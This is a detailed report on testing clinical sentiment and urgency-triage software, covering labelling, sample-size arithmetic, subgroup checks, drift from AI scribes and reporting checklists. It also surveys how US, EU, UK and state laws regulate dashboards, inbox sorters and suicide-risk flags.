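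At least two people should label each text independently, without seeing the software's answer, because it may sway them. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the software is at fault. In *Examining a sentiment algorithm on session patient records*, a study of eating disorder treatment, two human raters agreed well with each other (kappa 0.68), but the software's kappa with each of them was only 0.29, and it scored the records as more positive than they did. The five clinicians who judged intensive care notes for Nagoor and colleagues agreed so rarely that no software could have matched all of them. A team whose raters agree that rarely should rewrite the labelling question before it tests any software.

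### How many messages to label

The number of labelled texts needed to estimate a sensitivity depends on the number of true cases among them:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The number of urgent messages needed to test the tool's sensitivity is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 urgent messages. If 5 percent of messages are urgent, the clinic has to label about 2,780 messages to find them.

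| Expected sensitivity | Margin | Urgent messages needed | Messages to label if 5% are urgent | If 1% are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | ±0.05 | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 |
| 0.90 | ±0.03 | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| 0.80 | ±0.05 | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |

A sample of 2,780 messages will contain 139 urgent ones on average, but about half of all samples that size will contain fewer. A clinic that wants a 90 percent chance of reaching 139 should plan for about 3,100 messages. At one minute per message, reading 2,780 messages takes one reader about 46 hours and three readers a combined 139 hours. The same sample also contains about 2,640 routine messages, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within about one percentage point.

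Reading every flagged message and only a sample of the others saves time, but it can give a less precise estimate of sensitivity than reading a random sample of the same size. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and staff confirm that 450 of the flagged messages are urgent. They also read 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged messages and find five urgent ones, which suggests 45 misses in total and a sensitivity of 0.91. Because five is such a small count, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.97. A plain random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about nine misses, which would narrow the range to about 0.85 to 0.97.

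A test that finds no misses needs a different calculation. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses among n urgent messages is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. GPT-5 caught all 134 urgent messages in the Mass General Brigham test, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/134, or about 2.2 percent. A health system with 10,000 urgent messages a year could therefore miss as many as about 220. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a team needs 300 urgent messages without a miss. If 5 percent of messages are urgent, the team must label about 6,000 to find that many. One miss among 134 would raise the upper limit to about 3.5 percent.

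Both formulas assume that the messages are independent and randomly sampled. Ten messages from one patient about the same symptom give less information than ten messages from ten patients. Messages selected because they contain alarming words are not a random sample, and they make any tool look better.

### What the tool adds to what staff already have

The simplest baselines are a short list of keywords and a program that always gives the most common label. The most important baseline is current practice. If an assistant who sorts the inbox catches 80 percent of urgent messages, a tool that catches 90 percent is an improvement. If the assistant catches 97 percent, replacing her with the tool would raise the share of urgent messages missed from 3 percent to 10 percent. Finding out requires testing her on the same labelled sample as the tool. Net benefit, explained in the section on thresholds,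 puts the tool, the assistant and the keyword list on one scale.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a result. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 631 patients with acute pancreatitis, in which a model that included the sentiment of nursing notes had an AUROC of 0.812. This was 0.080 higher than that of SOFA, a score of organ failure, but only 0.020 higher than that of SAPS-II. The model's other variables may account for some of its advantage, so measuring the value of sentiment requires comparing the same model with and without the sentiment score. For their own proposal, Martin-Loeches and Cai also want a comparison with reviews that clinicians start themselves.

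### Hard cases

A random sample contains few examples of any one difficulty, so a tool can get every abbreviation wrong and still have high overall accuracy. Pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature test each difficulty directly. The invented pairs below are for a tool that judges urgency.

| Feature | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Denies chest pain." | "Reports chest pain." | Only the second is urgent |
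| Abbreviation | "SOB at rest." | "Short of breath at rest." | Same label |
| Mixed comment | "Lovely nurses, but they sent me home with someone else's insulin." | "They sent me home with someone else's insulin." | Both urgent |
| Understatement | "Bit of pressure in my chest, no rush." | "Awful pressure in my chest, please help!" | Both urgent |
| Disability | "I'm deaf and I need a new appointment." | "I need a new appointment." | Same label |

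"SOB" is standard shorthand for shortness of breath, but in product reviews it is an insult.

The team should report the failure rate for each feature separately and keep these results apart from those of the random sample. The pairs show which features a tool misreads, but only the random sample shows how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. By the rule of three, a tool that passes all 50 negation pairs could still fail 6 percent of such pairs. An LLM should label each pair several times because its answers vary. The team should also hide some pairs from whoever writes the prompt or adjusts the model, because a prompt written to fix known examples may still fail on new ones.

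### Other sites and other patients

External validation means testing a finished tool on data from another time, place or population, without further training. Sentiment research needs it more than most fields do. Martin-Loeches and Cai point out that two North American datasets dominate the work on clinical notes, and that the way staff write varies widely between hospitals, specialties and languages. They want at least one test in a health system with a different language and different record-keeping.

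A tool can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose 900 urgent messages come from native speakers and 100 from people writing in a second language. If the tool catches 92 percent of the first group's messages and 72 percent of the second group's, its overall sensitivity is 90 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 between two groups, a team needs about 200 urgent messages from each, or 4,000 messages per group if 5 percent of messages are urgent. A random sample will rarely include that many from a small group, so the team has to oversample that group. If a subgroup result is based on only 15 urgent messages, the team should report the tool's sensitivity for that subgroup as unknown, even if the result looks reassuring.

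For notes, Martin-Loeches and Cai also suggest comparing results by type of illness, and by the writer's job or grade if the model uses that information. Otherwise the model may learn the hospital's hierarchy instead of clinical concern.

### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the software runs on live messages or notes, but nobody who could act on the output sees it. This catches problems that a stored dataset cannot show. If doctors sign their notes late, a score may arrive too late to help. An attachment may not reach the software at all. The evaluation also shows how many flags staff would have received each day, which the unit can compare with its alert budget.

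The evaluation has to last until it includes enough true cases. A clinic that receives 300 messages a week, of which 5 percent are urgent, needs more than nine weeks to collect 139 urgent ones. The staff who label the messages should not see the software's output. If they find an urgent message that the clinic has missed, they must pass it on at once, even though this slightly changes the care being studied.

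Some tools decline to score sparse or heavily copied text, which can be sensible but can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose that 139 messages are urgent, and the tool scores 120 of them and flags 108. Its developer could report a sensitivity of 90 percent, but the tool has found only 108 of the 139 urgent messages, or 78 percent. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore ask for both the share of texts left unscored and the number of those that are true cases.

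### Effects on care

A tool can pass every accuracy test and still change nothing if staff treat patients the same way as before. A small, closely supervised live trial should come first, to find out whether staff understand the labels and what they do when they disagree with one. Martin-Loeches and Cai write that most of the work on a sepsis system already in use went into agreeing roles and training staff, rather than building the model. They add that clinicians trusted the system because they had seen it be right, not because anyone had explained the model. Such trust is risky because staff may check a tool less closely after it has been right in its first weeks.

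A larger trial can then compare clinics that use the tool with clinics that do not. For an inbox tool, a reasonable main measure is the time until a clinician reads an urgent message. The trial should also measure how long routine messages wait, because moving some messages up the queue moves others down. It is better to randomise whole clinics than single messages, since one team cannot easily work in two ways at once. This requires more data, because messages from the same clinic resemble one another. The sample has to grow by a factor of

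1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of urgent messages per clinic and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same clinic. With 20 urgent messages per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many messages.

### Drift

A tool's performance can change after it has passed these tests. This change, called drift, can happen even if the hospital has not touched the tool. Vendors update and replace models, and an LLM accessed over the internet may change with little notice. A hospital can ask for a fixed version and rerun its labelled test set before accepting a new one.

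A retest after an update should compare the old and new versions message by message as well as overall. Suppose each version misses 14 of the 139 urgent messages in the test set, but only six of the misses are the same. Both versions have a sensitivity of 90 percent, but the new one misses eight messages that the old one caught. If those eight are all from patients who play down their symptoms, the update has made the tool more dangerous for them.

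A fixed test set cannot detect changes in what people write. The largest current change is the spread of AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that machine-written notes fall outside the training of a model trained on notes written by people. Monitoring laboratory values and vital signs would not reveal the problem, so they consider monitoring the text itself mandatory.

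Suppose a doctor types "tearful, terrified re scan", and a scribe turns the same conversation into "The patient expressed some concern about the upcoming scan." The scribe's note is calmer, although the patient is just as frightened. If a hospital introduces scribes in March, the average tone of its notes could improve in April although nothing has changed for patients. Scribes could also make a search for stigmatizing language look more successful than it is, because they may write "reports" where a sceptical doctor would have typed "claims". Patients can also use chatbots to write their portal messages, which may make the messages longer and more polite.

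The discordance score that Martin-Loeches and Cai propose is especially vulnerable to changes in how notes are drafted, because it compares a risk estimated from notes with one estimated from measurements. Suppose both estimates are 10 percent for a patient, so the score is zero. If calmer drafting lowers the estimate from the notes to 5 percent, the score rises to about 0.75, and the scores of all the other patients on the unit shift similarly at the same time. Martin-Loeches and Cai would monitor the calibration of the two models separately and suspend alerts if the scores shifted across the unit without a change in the number of patients who deteriorate.

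Regular relabelling is the most direct check, but it is slow. A monthly sample of 100 messages contains about five urgent ones, far too few to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. Tracking the share of messages flagged can reveal a change sooner. If a tool normally flags 14 percent of 1,200 messages a month, random variation will rarely move that figure by more than two points, so a rise to 18 percent is worth investigating. The cause could be a new model, a new scribe or a flu outbreak. Recording which notes a scribe drafted, and scoring those notes separately, makes the cause easier to find. With patients' consent, a hospital could also have people label both the transcript and the drafted note for a sample of visits, to measure how much feeling the draft leaves out.

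### What the published standards ask for

Several research groups have written checklists for studies of medical AI. Some are reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose. Others are appraisal tools, sets of questions that help readers judge how much to trust a study.

| Standard | Use | What it asks that matters most for sentiment tools |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting studies of prediction models | Results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups; how the team chose the sample size and any cutoff |
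| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting studies that use LLMs | Model version, prompts, settings, and who labelled the text |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of diagnostic AI | Where the data came from, how the team ran the AI test, bias and fairness |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early, small-scale live use | Safety, human factors and early signs of clinical usefulness |
| PROBAST+AI | Appraising prediction models | Representative data, leakage, sample size, calibration and net benefit |
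| COSMIN | Appraising questionnaires and other measures of health | Whether the score measures what it claims to, is repeatable and responds to real change |

TRIPOD-LLM fits modern sentiment tools best. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items with 50 parts. Researchers should report how they developed the prompts, settings such as temperature (which controls randomness), and, for models whose workings are not public, the date they ran them. If people labelled text, the study should give the instructions with examples, the number of labellers and their background, the share of texts that more than one person labelled, and how well the labellers agreed.

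Morsy and colleagues got very different labels for the same hospital notes by changing only the prompt, so nobody could reproduce a study like theirs without its prompts.

STARD-AI suits tools that identify a condition a person already has, such as depression. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 items that are new or changed since the 2015 version of the checklist.

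A study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still be weak, because the guideline covers only what the study discloses. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging quality, 16 about how a team built a model and 18 about how it tested the model. Several address faults described in earlier sections. One is whether the information used for a prediction was available when the prediction was made, which rules out notes written after a decision to stop treatment. Another is whether the team tested the model on data without artificial balancing, which a test set built to have equal numbers of risky and ordinary messages would fail.

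One of the questions is whether the people who judged the outcome did so without knowing the model's inputs. This is hard to apply to text tools, because someone who labels a message for urgency has to read it. The closest equivalent is to hide the software's output from the labelers. Where possible, the team should also check the labels against something outside the text, such as the doctor's examination findings.

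A reviewer who wants to combine accuracy studies can use a related tool, *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026), which rates each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one rating to a whole study. That suits sentiment research, where a study may have solid evidence about accuracy on negative comments and almost none on neutral ones.

COSMIN applies when a hospital uses an average sentiment score to measure patient experience, and accurate labels are then not enough. The score should also agree with other measures of patient experience, as Norman and colleagues found when they compared comments with survey ratings, and it should change when care improves. Comparing hospitals' scores before and after a real improvement, such as shorter waiting times, would test whether the score changes as it should.

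### How published studies measure up

Reviews of neighbouring fields show how often researchers skip these steps. These reviews cover few sentiment tools, so they indicate common habits rather than a failure rate for sentiment analysis.

| Review | Studies | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* | 5 | None had a calibration plot, and only one model had been tested at another health system |
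| *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* | 226 | 69% reported sensitivity, but only 13% reported specificity |
| *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* | 23 | Many left out prompts and details of the data, and few discussed fairness |
| *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* | 8 | None gave its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline |

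The cancer studies leave out specificity, and without it a hospital with a different base rate can't work out how many of its own flags would be false alarms.

Reviews of prediction models are just as critical. Moons and colleagues report that most AI prediction studies in health were poorly conducted, often because of small samples, badly handled missing data or weak tests of performance. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found a smaller share of studies at low risk of bias than two earlier reviews, which had found 22 to 25 percent. It also criticises reviewers in its field, many of whom looked only at how well models rank people and ignored calibration.

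Sentiment research has some of the same gaps, including too few human labels and too few tests on independent data. The reviews that counted these gaps also have limits. The 83 papers in *Sentiment analysis in public health* include surveys and policy research that had no tool to test. Feizollah and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of their 52 studies of patient feedback, which is normal for a review that maps a field, so their counts show how common the methods are but not how many studies were sound.

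### How much testing a dashboard needs

People who use these tools differ in how much they test them. The first five English organisations to test Imperial College London's tool for patient comments checked its accuracy on 500 comments each. Norman and colleagues also tested whether their labels worked as a valid measure of patient experience. A triage tool tested as lightly as the Imperial tool would be unsafe.

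There is a good case for testing a dashboard only lightly. Without the software, nobody would read most of the patient comments. If a comment gets the wrong label, it goes in the wrong list, but staff can still open it there. A hospital that spends a year on validation also has less time to fix the problems its patients describe. One person can label 500 comments for the test in under three hours, at 20 seconds each.

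The argument for more testing is that dashboards are rarely used only for their original purpose. Once a ward has a score, managers compare it with the next ward's, and if the tool's error rates differ between the two, they can rank the wards in the wrong order. Staff may also never read a comment about being given the wrong tablets if the software labels it positive, which is a serious error.

Light testing seems enough if a dashboard only helps staff choose which comments to read and someone regularly reads a random sample of the comments labelled positive, but other uses need more testing.

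| Use | Minimum labelled sample | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helping staff find comments to read | About 500 comments | Hard cases, and a regular check of positive comments for safety incidents |
| Comparing wards or hospitals | Several hundred comments at each site | Error rates for each site and for the main patient groups |
| Ordering a clinical inbox | About 2,800 messages, and more for subgroups | All eight steps |
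| Detecting suicide risk in ordinary messages | About 93,000 messages if 0.15% show risk | All eight steps, with trained people ready to respond |

The sample for suicide risk is so large because, at that rate, 93,000 messages contain only about 139 true cases. Few organisations could label that many messages, so most would have to rely on a weaker estimate and say so. They could also limit the tool to a service where suicide risk is common, such as a crisis line, where a few hundred to a thousand conversations might be enough for the test.

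How much a hospital tests a sentiment tool should depend on how it uses the tool, even if that use changes after launch. If a manager starts quoting dashboard scores in nurses' appraisals, a test on 500 labelled comments is no longer enough. The hospital should either test the scores for that purpose or keep them out of appraisals.

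## What the law requires

Regulators also base their requirements on how a tool is used, but they look mainly at the use its maker declares. The same classifier can count as office software in one hospital and a medical device in another. Three tools of the kinds described earlier illustrate the difference: a dashboard that tracks satisfaction in patients' comments, a tool that sorts a clinic's inbox by urgency, and a flag that alerts staff to suicide risk.

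### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate a disease. The dashboard has no such purpose. In 2016 Congress also took software for running a health care facility, including business analytics, out of the device definition.

Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions as well. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, such software must meet four conditions to escape device regulation:

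1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

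Text easily meets the first condition, and a patient's description of symptoms meets the second. A tone score less clearly meets the second, because the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to care.

The urgency sorter may not meet the last two criteria. The FDA counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. It reasons that people have too little time to check a time-critical recommendation, and that urgency worsens automation bias. The guidance has no example about portal messages, but a sorter that looks for possible heart attacks closely resembles the sepsis alarm, while one that only separates refill requests from scheduling questions resembles office software.

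To meet the third condition, software must make recommendations only to health care professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a state licence, registration or certificate to provide care. Some of the medical assistants who sort portal messages have no such credential.

How far ahead a suicide-risk flag predicts may decide whether the FDA enforces device rules against it. The FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. By analogy, a score that helps a psychiatrist plan next year's care has a better case for exemption than an alert that a patient is in danger tonight.

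Software must show the basis even for the slower score. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments counts as a device because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. An LLM that answers "high risk" without giving reviewable grounds would probably count as a device for the same reason.

Different guidance covers apps for the public. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a low-risk product may claim to help people relax or manage stress, but not to screen for or diagnose a disease. It may suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as it does not name a condition or call the result abnormal. A journalling app could therefore probably write "Your entries have been gloomier this month, and talking to a professional may help" without FDA review. "Your entries suggest depression" would fall outside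 the policy, even though the same classifier, with the same error rate, could produce both messages. The FDA adds that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

### Device law in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 includes prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes that make software a device. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm to someone's health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. In class I, the maker usually declares compliance itself.

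The dashboard is not a device under these rules. A sorter that affects how soon a clinician sees a patient with chest pain probably belongs in class IIa or higher, and so does a suicide-risk flag for clinicians. The regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without a notified body, but they must document the device and justify why no equivalent product on the market would do. A hospital that builds its own sorter around an LLM could therefore avoid the outside assessment that a company would need to sell the same sorter.

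Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law and do not list prediction or prognosis as medical purposes. Much standalone software falls into class I there, so its maker registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and declares that it complies. The same sorter could need a notified body's assessment in Ireland but not in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes.

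The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards for health IT, whether or not it is a medical device: DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinician responsible for it, so someone has to consider what happens if the sorter misses an urgent message, but neither sets a minimum sensitivity.

### Emotion recognition in the EU AI Act

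The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), this definition covers software that infers emotion from keystrokes but not software that infers it from the content of writing. The Commission's example concerns the tone of an article, not a patient's message, but its list of exclusions includes any sentiment inferred without biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

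The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the exception narrowly and would not let an employer use it to detect burnout or depression. A hospital could still score the words in its nurses' emails for burnout without breaching this ban, but it could not measure their typing rhythm for the same purpose, because typing rhythm is biometric data. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Software that analysed both the words and the sound of crisis-line calls, as the VA has planned in the United States, would be high-risk in the EU because it analysed the sound.

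The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, cultural variation in how people express emotion, and the risk of discrimination as reasons for caution about emotion recognition. All three objections also apply to text. For example, GPT-4o-mini has falsely detected anger in tweets with many AAVE features. The exemption for text is therefore not evidence that text is a safer source.

The Act may not cover the simplest tools at all. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A lexicon that adds up fixed word values is probably excluded, although lexicons make many of the worst errors on medical text. Device law covers software of any kind, so it can apply to lexicons too.

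### High-risk triage and the postponed dates

A text tool can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose. The high-risk category includes AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment under product law, as medical devices in class IIa and above do. It also includes uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

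The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from health care. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment, and so is a chatbot that uses language processing to judge the severity of messages to an emergency mental health service. Software that books medical appointments is not high-risk, and neither is software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out key words without classifying the call. Software that sorts messages in an ordinary clinic inbox does not closely resemble any of these examples, so it is more likely to become high-risk as a medical device.

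Having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Another of the Commission's examples is software that alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls in a queue, which is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. The Act exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission would also judge connected modules as one system if their joint output influences a decision, so a company could not sell a "sentiment module" as low-risk if its scores helped to rank emergency patients.

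Makers of high-risk tools must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But makers of emergency triage tools that are not medical devices check their own compliance, so a high-risk classification does not guarantee that anyone outside the company has tested the tool.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, after the recent amendments they start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the examples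 may change in the final version.

### State laws on AI in therapy

Illinois law covers the text tools that the EU definition leaves out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". It does not mention biometric data, so a professional who uses a classifier that labels a client's message "hopeless" appears to break the rule. The state's licensing department can investigate suspected violations (IDFPR, 2025), and the statute allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

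The ban applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, psychiatric nurses and several other professions, but the definition leaves out physicians. A psychiatrist could therefore use a suicide-risk flag that a psychologist in the same clinic could not. Religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy are also exempt. Volunteers on a crisis line are usually not licensed professionals, so the ban would not normally apply to them.

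Therapists may still have AI analyse anonymised data to follow clients' progress or find trends, if a licensed professional reviews the result. The Act does not define "detect", so the line between permitted and prohibited analysis is unclear. Charting average distress across 200 anonymised clients looks permissible, but using the same software on one named client does not.

A reasonable case for the ban is that it keeps the judgment with someone who knows the client and spares clients false alarms. But the ban makes no exception for consent, so a therapist who sees a client every two weeks cannot have software check the messages in between, even if the client asks for it.

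Other states mostly regulate chatbots. Nevada's law is the closest to Illinois's. It bars mental health providers from using AI in care they give directly to patients, but allows it for administrative work. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of what users tell them. New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship.

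| State | In force since | Does it reach a text classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | No, only mental health chatbots |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Probably, if a provider uses the result in direct care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Yes, if a therapist uses it to detect a client's emotions or mental state |
| New York | November 2025 | Only inside companion chatbots, where the law requires detection of suicidal thoughts |
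| California | January 2026 | Only inside companion chatbots, which must respond to suicidal thoughts |

Illinois forbids psychologists to use software that detects suicidal thoughts, while New York and California in effect require chatbot companies to use it. Neither New York nor California sets a minimum sensitivity or a limit on false alarms.

### Consent and privacy

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals and clinics use patients' messages and notes for treatment and quality improvement without asking each patient. If an outside company processes the text, it must sign a contract to protect the data. Research usually needs the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board or the removal of identifying details.

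HIPAA does not cover a post on social media or an entry in a journalling app that has no link to a health provider. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers some of what HIPAA leaves out. It protects health information that a company infers about a consumer, including by algorithm, and requires consent to collect it unless the company needs it to fulfil the consumer's own request. A "depressed" label that a company derives from someone's shopping messages could therefore count as health data under the Act.

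Some places also require specific consent. In Illinois, a therapist who uses AI on recorded or transcribed sessions must first explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the client's agreement. Accepting broad terms of use, like those Crisis Text Line relied on when it shared data with Loris, does not count.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. The Court of Justice has held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly or the revealed information is wrong. An organisation that scans public posts for signs of depression, as Samaritans Radar did, would therefore need one of those grounds even for posts it flags by mistake. UK law has kept the same basic categories.

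The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision when another organisation relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that staff almost always follow. People can also demand that inaccurate data about them be corrected, which would help a patient with a false "hostile" label only if she knew about it.

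### The three tools under all the rules

The table assumes that each tool analyses only the words of a text and that a company sells it for the stated purpose.

| Rule | Satisfaction dashboard | Urgency sorter for a clinic inbox | Suicide-risk flag for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Not a device | Probably a device if it looks for emergencies | Probably a device if it warns of immediate danger or hides its basis |
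| EU device law | Not a device | Probably class IIa or higher | Probably class IIa or higher |
| Device law in Great Britain | Not a device | Possibly a class I device | Possibly a class I device |
| Emotion recognition in the EU | No | No | No |
| High-risk in the EU | No | From August 2028 if it needs a notified body | The same, or from December 2027 if it triages emergencies without being such a device |
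| Illinois ban | Not aimed at this use | Applies if a therapist uses it to detect distress | Applies to therapists, not physicians |
| Privacy law | Applies to identifiable comments | Applies | Applies, with strict limits on inferred health data |
| Legal to use with no outside check of accuracy? | Yes, in all three places | In Great Britain if it is class I; in the US if it only sorts by topic | In Great Britain if it is class I; in the US if it meets all four FDA conditions |

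A hospital in the EU that builds its own sorter or flag may also be able to use it without an outside check. A chatbot company that monitors its own users and does not present the monitoring as medical may not need an outside check in any of the three places.

A tool may affect patients before it gets a check that the rules require. The sepsis alarm in the FDA's example is clearly a device, yet hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance, and its poor results in Michigan became known only after it was in wide use.
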